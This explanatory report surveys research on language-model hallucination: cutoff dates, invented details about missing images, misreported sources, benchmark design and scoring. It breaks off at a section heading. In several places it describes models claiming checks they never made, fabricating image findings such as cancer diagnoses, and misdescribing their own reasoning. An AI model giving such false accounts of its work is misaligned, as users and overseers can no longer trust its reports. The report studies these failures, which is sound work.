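Developers usually publish a cutoff date, but it is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. Knowledge of the months just before the cutoff is probably patchy, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Still, *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, found that models performed much worse on claims from after their cutoff.

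### Images and files that the user never attached

"What is the number plate of the car in this photo?" has no available answer if the photo failed to upload. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked questions like this in 20 subject areas without supplying any images. They tested leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

On average, the models described details of the missing image in more than 60% of their replies, without expressing doubt or mentioning that there was no image. With extra instructions like those testers often add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The invented details included number plates, expiry dates and medical findings.

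Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five nonexistent medical images, 200 times each: a brain scan, a chest X-ray, a heart trace, a tissue slide and a skin photo. It sometimes reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often reported a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photo failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

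*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the problem to training, which never shows the model how to respond when the relevant image is missing. Without that image, the model answers as if it had inferred the image's contents from the question. Additional training eliminated these errors for blank images, but some remained when the model received a different image from the same field. After this training, the model also declined some questions that came with the right image.

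Both papers use "hallucination" only for false details in answers about real inputs, so they don't count these errors as hallucinations. Under the definition used here, the invented details are fabrications. A missing PDF or spreadsheet seems likely to cause similar errors, but Asadi and colleagues' rates cover only visual questions.

The wording of a question also affects how a model responds to a missing image. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it was less accurate than when they asked the question as if an image were there. The model may be more cautious when it is explicitly asked to guess.

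### The model's own actions, version and reasons

A chatbot that can't open web pages may still answer "Yes, I checked it" when a user asks "Did you check that link?" Its training text contains many exchanges in which someone asks for a check and a helpful person reports having done it. A chatbot with web access can also claim a check it didn't make, so a log of the pages it opened is better evidence than its answer.

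Some requests in AbstentionBench are beyond what a text-only model can do, and a model passes by explaining its limits. The scores measure whether a model abstained, but not how often it falsely claimed to have finished the work. The prompt that raised abstention stated that the models had no tools and couldn't run code or access the internet.

"Which version are you?" resembles a question about a recent event. Developers usually name and announce a model after collecting its pretraining text, so the text mostly describes earlier models. A model can give its own name reliably only if its developer supplies that name, either in later training or in instructions included with each conversation. Otherwise it may give the name of an older or better-known model. A model's statements about its own cutoff date need the same caution.

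When a user asks a model how it reached an answer, the model has to generate an explanation just as it generated the answer. It learned to explain from explanations that people wrote, which may not match its own computation. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, when the model added 36 and 59, one part of its network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model incorrectly said it had carried the one, the method taught in schools.

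Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The models could often work out the answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge. But their explanations described features of images they had never received, so the visual evidence was fabricated even when the answer was correct.

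In a more extreme case, the researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same dataset, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without seeing any images. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the information it describes, even when the answer is correct.

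The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation as a separate failure from hallucination. The two overlap when the written reasoning contains an invented fact, such as a shadow on an X-ray the model never received.

### Familiar questions with a changed detail

A user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Hu and colleagues report that many models recommend walking, but the user needs to bring the car to wash it. The question closely resembles a familiar one about short trips, for which walking is usually sensible, so the detail that changes the answer is easy to overlook.

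Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday problems of this kind, each with two possible answers. In one problem, a payroll department scans receipts, while a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund. The user asks whether to give payroll the original or a copy. The right answer is a copy, since the agency needs the original, but a model chose the original. On 211 of the 500 problems, at least one of the four models tested gave the wrong answer. Language models helped to write and check the problems, and a few of the published examples are stilted enough that a reader might dispute the intended answer.

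The table shows the error rates on these problems alongside those from the same paper's test with pairs of similar scientists. The scientist figures cover all 2,925 questions, in the version that included only the two names and the description.

| Model | Everyday problems | Scientists, little or no reasoning | Scientists, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.60% | 2.50% | 3.15% |
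| GPT-5.2 | 8.80% | 11.76% | 10.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.20% | 23.90% | 6.22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.40% | 37.23% | 10.56% |

More reasoning greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek on the scientist questions, but made little difference to GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini helped write these questions, which may have given it an advantage. All four developers have since released newer models, so these error rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

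Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between associations that a model has learned. In the car-wash question, "50 metres" suggests walking and "car wash" suggests bringing the car. In simplified form, their model says

odds of the wrong answer ≈ (f_wrong / f_right) × (s_wrong / s_right)

where f is how often each association occurs in training text and s is how strongly it leads to its own answer. If the training text links short distances with walking ten times as often as it links car washes with bringing a car, and both links are equally strong, the odds are ten to one in favour of walking.

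This result assumes that the rest of the question doesn't shift the balance between the two associations. That is a strong assumption, because a capable model should use the rest of the question to shift it. A more general version lets the context multiply or divide the weight of each association by up to a factor B. The more common association is then guaranteed to keep the greater weight only if its frequency advantage exceeds B². A tenfold advantage is enough when B is 3, but not necessarily when B is 4.

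The researchers couldn't inspect the models' training text, so they did not measure these frequencies. They ruled out a simple preference for the more famous scientist, because all the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. A link between a particular person and a particular prize, post or university may matter more than general fame.

### Hallucinations or reasoning failures?

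Hu and colleagues call these errors hallucinations because the answers are fluent and conflict with information in the question. To a user, they may look no different from invented facts. When DeepSeek V3.2 rated its confidence without reasoning, it averaged about 85 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers about scientists. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also uses the term broadly. It sorted 200 hallucinated answers by cause and attributed most of them to incorrect reasoning steps.

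Errors on familiar questions with a changed detail are reasoning failures under Fan and colleagues' definition, because the model has the information it needs but uses it badly. Abstaining would also be the wrong remedy, because these questions have an answer.

To check what the models knew, Hu and colleagues asked separately whether each scientist met the deciding condition, such as having won the Nobel Prize in Physics. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had picked the wrong scientist. No model missed both in more than 5.5% of such cases. These figures probably overstate what the models knew, since random guessing on two yes-or-no questions would get both right a quarter of the time.

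The everyday problems are better described as tests of reasoning. They state the relevant facts, and a model that recommends walking to the car wash has not invented anything. The scientist questions test reasoning too, but they also require the model to recall who won which prize. Hu and colleagues say their tests don't cover open-ended fabrication caused by missing knowledge, so their error rates can't be compared with rates for invented references or packages.

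The two types of question also need different remedies. When the researchers supplied full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model configurations made no errors, and the worst was wrong on 3.38% of the questions. Extra documents would do little for the car-wash question, which already contains all the information needed to answer it.

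## How web search and supplied documents change the risk

Most chatbots can now search the web, and many accept uploaded documents. Either way, software adds text to the model's input before it answers. For a web search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns extracts from several pages, and the model may open some of the pages in full. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

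Sources help most when a model lacks a fact that somebody has published. They also add new ways to fail. The model can find the wrong text, miss the relevant part or report it inaccurately, so an answer can be wrong even when every link in it works.

### Short questions with a published answer

When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA without search, it answered 49% of the questions correctly. Fan and colleagues note that its reasoning version reached 95.1% with web search. They add that about 3% of the benchmark is probably faulty, which leaves little room for higher scores. GPT-4o Search Preview, an older model, reached 90%.

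SimpleQA suits search unusually well because each question has one short, undisputed answer that shouldn't change over time. A search engine can often return that answer in a single extract for the model to copy.

Search tools also improved accuracy on FACTS, a factuality benchmark from Google. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* urges some scepticism because Google designed the test and its own model scored highest. However, Google kept part of the test private to stop developers from tuning their models to it.

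### Long answers that must cite their sources

Fan and colleagues designed HALLUHARD to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

| Field | Questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 250 | An earlier study of legal research tools, plus 50 modelled on California bar exams |
| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5–30 citations and half with more than 1,000 |
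| Medicine | 250 | Clinical guidelines published before 2023 |
| Coding | 200 | Requests involving Python, R, Scala or Elixir |

Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-up questions, each of which another language model writes after reading the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions each in law, research and medicine and checked five claims from each reply, which gave up to 1,500 claims per field for each model.

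An automated judge based on GPT-5 mini looks for the cited source and compares its details with the citation. It then reads the source, including PDFs, to see whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails, even if only one citation detail is wrong or the source supports part of the claim. For example, the judge rejected a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that don't change.

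Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten replies about research. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of decisions about content. The judge matched their agreed verdicts on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. An older automatic method that reads only search extracts matched them on 81.8% of content decisions.

Coding replies rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole reply and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The coding figures below are therefore shares of replies, while the others are shares of claims.

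| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Averaged over the four fields, search cut the hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives a rate of about 30% with search for both models, which is too low for GPT-5.2.

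Search greatly reduced errors in research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in coding, where the error rate rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Search may help less in law because bar exam questions often depend on well-known rules, which a model may already remember.

The 84% rate includes any true claims attached to the wrong paper, so the share of false claims may be lower. A model without search has to produce both a fact and a source for it from memory. Some of the improvement from search must come from matching true claims to suitable sources.

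Without search, the larger GPT-5 models also had lower average rates: 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average from 58.8% to 53.8%, and adding search then lowered it further, by a larger amount. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, did no better than its ordinary one.

More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at the low, medium and high settings. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more opportunities to hallucinate.

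All of these models date from the second half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The differences between fields and between kinds of error are probably a better guide to current models than the rates themselves.

### From invented sources to misreported ones

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also published separate rates for reference failures and content-grounding failures. The content-grounding figures include nearly all the claims with a bad reference, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. The last column is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate, which leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but misreport what it contains.

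| Share of claims about research | Reference failure | Content-grounding failure | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Web search removed more than three-quarters of the reference failures in both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It also halved the share of claims in which Opus 4.5 misreported a real source, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2.

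The errors that remain with web search are harder to notice. The share of hallucinated claims that had a correct reference rose from 63% without search to 88% with it for GPT-5.2, and from 54% to 76% for Opus 4.5. Checking that a cited paper exists catches many of the errors a model makes from memory, but few of those it makes with search.

Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier to get right because many web pages repeat them, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from their search results. A model that has only a title and an abstract may cite the paper correctly and then make up a plausible sample size or result.

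The choice of sources probably matters too. Claude cited many more encyclopedia-like pages, while GPT more often found research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open and state their main points plainly, so some of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from using easier sources. That advantage is of little help to someone who needs to know what the original study found.

### Errors over a conversation

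In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. A model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own mistakes, and Fan and colleagues argue that it builds on those mistakes. As evidence, they found that some incorrect references from the first reply to research questions reappeared in later replies. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references (20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

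Repeated references can explain only part of the rise, because five of the seven models in the study repeated fewer than a tenth of theirs. A model can also build on an earlier mistake without citing the same source again, for instance by applying a legal rule that it got wrong. The later questions may also have been harder. The program that wrote the legal follow-ups had instructions to make them specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. Replacing the model's first answer with a corrected one, then asking the same follow-up, would help separate these explanations.

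In coding conversations, by contrast, later replies contained fewer hallucinations. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. A broad request leaves the model to choose packages and functions, and it may choose ones that don't exist. By the time the user asks for a small change, most of those choices are already in the conversation.

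### Working from a supplied document

If a user supplies the document, the model doesn't have to find it. The best-known test of how models handle supplied documents is a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that makes software for answering questions from documents. Models summarise a set of articles, and Vectara's own detection program, HHEM, checks whether each article supports its summary.

Vectara replaced the original articles because the best models' scores had become too close to distinguish them. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* says the new set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. It also reports that Vectara last updated the results in May 2026, so the newest models are missing. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the scores because Vectara has not released the articles, and the public version of HHEM may behave differently from the one Vectara uses.

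The scores also depend heavily on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers then at Vectara, introduces a different detector, FaithJudge, which uses hallucinations that people have already marked in other models' responses to the same article. FaithJudge agreed with people notably more often than earlier automatic methods did, but it is harder to extend to new articles because people must first label responses to them. The paper reports that even leading models still hallucinated frequently when working from supplied text.

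Fan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows an instruction to use only the supplied text. A model that adds a true fact from memory to a summary violates that instruction but may not have invented anything.

A model writing a summary can also choose what to include, whereas a question may ask for something the document leaves out. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by Earn Honest Dollar, used pairs of web pages that differed by one row, so that only one had the requested detail. Both pages included a tempting substitute. For example, a page without a current price might say "Was $493.00", and a page without an author might name the person who checked the facts.

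When told to leave a field empty if its value was not on the page, and not to guess, the 16 models still filled in 20% of the missing fields, compared with 71% without the instruction. Gemini 3.8 Flash filled in 1 of 36 missing fields instead of 14, and GPT-5.6 Sol filled in 6 instead of 30. Three paid services for extracting data from web pages also received the instruction, and the worst of them, Firecrawl, still filled in 24 of 36.

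The test was small, with one run per system, and its publisher runs a marketplace for AI services. It may also exaggerate the effect of the instruction, since filling every field is a reasonable response to a prompt that doesn't say fields may be left empty. Still, giving an old price as the current one is much like the errors in HALLUHARD, because in both cases the model presents real text from a page as something it is not.

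Current models did better on Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a 2026 test with 204 questions that asks for a figure missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable. These scores come from different models and tasks than those from the paired web pages. The gap may also reflect the decoys, since a missing figure is easier to detect when nothing nearby resembles it.

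### Answers about the news

Answers to news questions depend on search because the events are often more recent than a model's training text. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions.

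They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing attribution or a source that did not support the statement, were the most common and appeared in 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

An answer could count towards the 45% if it was true but named no source, or if it presented an opinion as fact, so the figure is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to one, although it also includes outdated information. All four companies have updated their products since then.

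For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a later audit, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The audit tests skills similar to those needed for news questions, including detecting that a policy has changed, although it isn't specifically about news.

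Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. They also named their sources inconsistently and, in a few cases, gave materially different answers to the same question.

Few of these problems require the model to invent anything. It can accurately report a government page that is two years old, or a rule that applies only in England. The answer misleads because the model leaves out the date or place that limited the original statement. Someone who follows the link may find the sentence the model used and conclude that the answer is right.

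### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases have added chatbots that answer from the companies' own collections of cases and statutes. Some advertised these tools as free from hallucinated citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on 2024 versions of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4, which answered from memory. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so an answer could count as hallucinated without including a made-up case.

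When asked which standard US courts apply to abortion restrictions, for example, the LexisNexis tool gave the one from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. That case did set the standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A search for the most relevant text can easily return a famous case that no longer applies, because lawyers and judges wrote about it for thirty years.

Most of HALLUHARD's legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study. Opus 4.5 with search failed on 33% of its claims about these and the added bar exam questions. That figure isn't comparable to the study's rates, which are shares of whole answers. An answer with ten claims counts as wrong there even if only one claim is wrong.

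Finding the right law does not guarantee a right answer either. In Akarajaradwong and colleagues' test of Thai law, even the best model still lost points when it had the right sections, and some of those losses must have come from how it applied the law.

### Which questions search makes safer

Search makes a question fairly safe when a reliable page states the answer in a sentence, as is the case for most SimpleQA questions. Examples include the date of a recent election and the birthplace of a minor politician whose official biography gives it. Search can also settle whether a package or paper exists, if the model looks in the right registry or index.

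A question about what a source contains is riskier, because the model has to read the source as well as find it. Code also follows this pattern. In HALLUHARD, models invented function names more often than packages, and a search result can confirm a package's name without listing its functions. Search halved GPT-5.2's coding errors.

If nobody has published the answer, search can help only by leading the model to abstain. A search for a private person's birthday may instead return results about someone else with the same name. Search cannot help with a question about how much the user's dog weighs.

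Search can even add errors if few pages discuss a subject and one of them is false. Chatbots had access to Germain's invented hot-dog ranking only through search.

None of this helps if the model doesn't search. Many chatbots leave that decision to the model, which has to detect when its knowledge is missing or out of date. A model that judges this as badly as OLMo 2 did in Ye and colleagues' test could skip the search when it most needs one, especially if it has learned an old answer and nothing indicates that the answer has changed. A partly familiar name might have the same effect.

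Fan and colleagues used each developer's default search settings and reported one rate for each model and field. Those rates combine errors in reading a source with any errors the model made because it never looked for one. A search can also fail partway, when a site blocks automated visitors or a PDF won't open, and the model may then complete the answer from memory.

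## How evaluations locate a model's weak areas

A single invented answer is weak evidence about which other questions are risky. To find a model's weak areas, testers ask it many questions, sort them into groups and compare how often it goes wrong in each group. HALLUHARD compared four fields, and PHANTOMBENCH compared four ways of asking about an invented thing. Other tests group questions by subject, wording or difficulty. These comparisons help a user only if the differences persist when someone repeats the questions or asks new ones from the same groups.

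### Subject: AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience measures what models can recall without search. Its first version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

Jackson and colleagues had an automated agent, built on GPT-5, write the questions from academic and industry sources. The agent then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law by adding that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020, and it dropped one about the date the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

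Each model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct because it is less precise than the question requires, and 28.0 is incorrect.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Its main score is an index:

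index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or if it declines every question. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The highest accuracy in that first test was 39%. On the same version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis later recorded 57% for GPT-5.5 and then 67% for Claude Fable 5.1.

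In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, lists 3,000 questions for the new version. Models scored an average of 2 points lower on it. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with an index of 48, but Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

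### Two models with the same index

Two models can reach the same index in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68.4% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 70.0%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions (0.700 × 31.6%). Gemini 4 Argon answered 48.3% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 4.3%, so it was wrong on about 2% of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index |
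|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 70.0% | 22.1% | 46.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 46.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |

For Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis gives the accuracy and the index, and the other two figures follow from them.

Fable 5.1 gives a definite answer to about nine in ten of these questions, and roughly a quarter of those answers are wrong. Argon gives a definite answer to only half of them, but just one in 23 of those answers is wrong.

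The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If it subtracted three times as much, Fable 5.1's score would fall to about 2 and Argon's only to about 42. If it subtracted half as much, Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Argon 47. Fable 5.1 might therefore suit someone looking for ideas to check, while Argon is the better choice for someone who can't check the answers. Fable 5.2 scores higher than Argon unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about three times the credit for a right one.

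The hallucination rate can mislead when reported alone. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' original version, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must be declining nearly all of them.

### What scores by subject can show

In November 2025, no model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues concluded that users should choose a model for their own subject instead of the overall leader.

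These results help a user choose between models, but they are less useful for finding one model's weak areas. Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each domain, so the best model in law appears green and the worst appears red. A model can appear green in law and red in health even though it makes more errors in law, if the law questions are harder for all models. Even the raw scores would not show whether law is riskier, because the agent may have written harder questions in some domains than in others.

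Scores for single topics are also imprecise. The original 6,000 questions average about 143 per topic. If a model would get half of all possible questions on a topic right, its score on 143 of them will usually fall between 42% and 58% by chance. If version 1.1 kept the 42 topics, it has about 71 questions on each, and the range widens to 38–62%. The hallucination rate is even less precise because it excludes questions the model got right, which would leave about 15 per topic for Fable 5.2.

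AA-Omniscience also has gaps because all its questions are in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. *MSQA* (2026), a set of short factual questions written in several languages, also covers local culture. The models' most common error was misidentifying a cultural symbol. They often recognised the region or topic but named something better known worldwide.

Some tests separate questions by the ability they require. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 questions that depend mainly on reasoning and 500 that depend mainly on knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge questions. These figures are not hallucination rates, because an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. The two halves may also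 differ in difficulty. Still, the results suggest that recalling obscure facts remains a weakness even in models that reason very well.

Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. It removes near-duplicates and questions with unreliable reference answers, and balances the topics. Without this balancing, a model can look weak overall because the test contains many questions about one of its weak subjects.

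The FACTS suite, also from 2025, has separate tests for recalling facts, using web search, staying faithful to a supplied document and answering questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro led the first results with 68.8% overall, but it scored about 84% with search and 46% on images. A user who saw only the overall score would not know that the model was much weaker on images.

### Wording

Two questions about the same subject can differ in their risk of a wrong answer because of their wording. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for features of wording associated with wrong answers. They used GPT-4o to label 369,837 questions from 13 public datasets for 17 features, such as negation, rare words and lack of specific detail. They measured length and sentence structure with standard software.

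The researchers then produced six paraphrases of each question and had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o answer them. Paraphrasing reduces the chance that the model has memorized a published question and its answer. They classed a question as "safe" if none of the six answers counted as hallucinated, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

Watson and colleagues scored each answer with a weighted sum. Another model's yes-or-no verdict contributed 60%, and two measures of how closely the answer's wording matched the reference contributed 30% and 10%. An answer counted as hallucinated if the total exceeded 0.5. The wording measures can never change the result, because they add at most 0.4 and the verdict adds either 0.6 or nothing. The study therefore measures how often a language model judged GPT-4o's answers wrong, regardless of whether GPT-4o had invented something,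 reasoned badly or repeated a popular error.

To separate the effects of the features, the researchers fitted an ordinal model, which is suited to outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them:

log [P(risk ≤ k) / P(risk > k)] = τ_k − (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here k is either "safe" or "borderline", and τ_k is its estimated cut-off. Each x describes one feature of the question, such as 1 if the question contains a negation and 0 if it doesn't. When the other features stay the same, a feature multiplies the odds of a riskier category by e^β, the odds ratio.

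| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lacks specific detail ("Tell me about Tesla") | 2.38 |
| Has complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Contains a negation | 1.36 |
| Has a pronoun or similar word that refers back to something | 1.24 |
| Uses rare words | 1.10 |
| Takes something for granted | 1.06 |
| Is about a specialised field | 1.00 |
| Is longer | 0.81 |
| Has more clauses | 0.77 |
| Has a verifiable answer | 0.33 |

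An odds ratio multiplies the odds that a question is risky, not the probability. If a question has a 20% chance of being risky, its odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 2.38 gives a chance of 37%, and multiplying them by 0.33 gives about 8%.

The result for rare words is consistent with the evidence that models do badly on rarely recorded facts, because a question about a rare fact can use only common words, as in "When did the village hall open?" A question with a rare word can also be easy, such as "What does heteroscedasticity mean?", since the answer is in any statistics textbook.

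The weak result for questions that take something for granted does not show that false premises are harmless, because Watson and colleagues did not separate false assumptions from true ones. GPT-4o marked 87% of the questions as containing an assumption, and most of those assumptions must have been true.

The strong result for vague questions may partly come from the datasets, which give each question a fixed reference answer. A model that chooses another reasonable reading of a vague question may therefore be marked wrong. This might explain why *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that research agents did not hallucinate more when users left out details.

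The effect of answerability has a similar problem. GPT-4o both answered the questions and decided which ones had a verifiable answer, based on the supplied text or widely known facts. If it tended to call a question answerable when it knew the answer, the label would predict its accuracy without revealing much about the wording.

Two of the results seem to contradict each other. Questions that GPT-4o labelled as having complex clauses were riskier, but questions in which the software counted more clauses were safer. This may be because some questions came with a passage containing the answer. The researchers included the passage when they measured length, and if they also included it when they counted clauses, a high count would often mean that the model had a text to work from. The odds ratios come from a version of the analysis that did not adjust for whether a question came with a passage.

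The share of risky questions was 8% when the model had to extract the answer from a passage, 23% for multiple-choice questions, and 45% for open questions. These groups contain partly different questions, but the pattern fits the evidence that supplying documents reduces fabrication.

Watson and colleagues found that the main results held when they removed any one dataset, but they tested only one model, and only in English. They also didn't rewrite vague questions to see whether the answers improved, so the odds ratios describe associations and may not predict what a user would gain by rewording a question.

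A change to the prompt that seems helpful can make answers worse. The ODI, a British institute that studies the use of data, tested models on questions about UK government services. When the researchers gave the models examples to follow, the answers became shorter and less accurate.

### Difficulty

A model may answer school-level chemistry questions reliably but fail on specialist ones, so a single chemistry score doesn't describe its performance on either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates what each question requires and uses the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed.

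They use 18 scales, which cover several kinds of knowledge and reasoning, among other things. A language model reads a question and rates its demand on each scale, starting from 0 for a question that doesn't need the ability at all. The researchers then plot how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In simplified form, for a single scale,

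P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − demand)))

where s is how sharply success falls as demand rises. Suppose that a model has an ability of 4 in natural science and s is 1.5. It would then have an 82% chance of answering a question with a demand of 3 and an 18% chance of answering one with a demand of 5.

The researchers trained a separate program on the ratings for all 18 scales to predict a model's results on unseen questions. Its predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024. It also did better than programs that predicted success directly from the text of the question, especially on kinds of task missing from its training data.

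That 88% should be compared with the accuracy of a program that always predicts success, which would be 75% if the model answers 75% of the questions correctly. The ratings also predict only whether the model will succeed, and they count declining to answer as failure. To predict fabrication, a tester would also need to know how often the model answers when it doesn't know the answer, which varies enormously between models such as Argon and Fable 5.1.

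This method may work especially poorly for rarely recorded facts. A question about a private person's birthday requires no advanced knowledge, so a scale based on expertise could rate it as easy even though no model can answer it. *MSQA* comes closer to measuring rarity. Its easy questions cover widely shared cultural knowledge, its medium ones regional details, and its hard ones less visible history, institutions, language and folklore. Eight models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones.

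How hard people find a question is a poor substitute for such ratings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between people's accuracy and models' accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

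### Asking the same thing again

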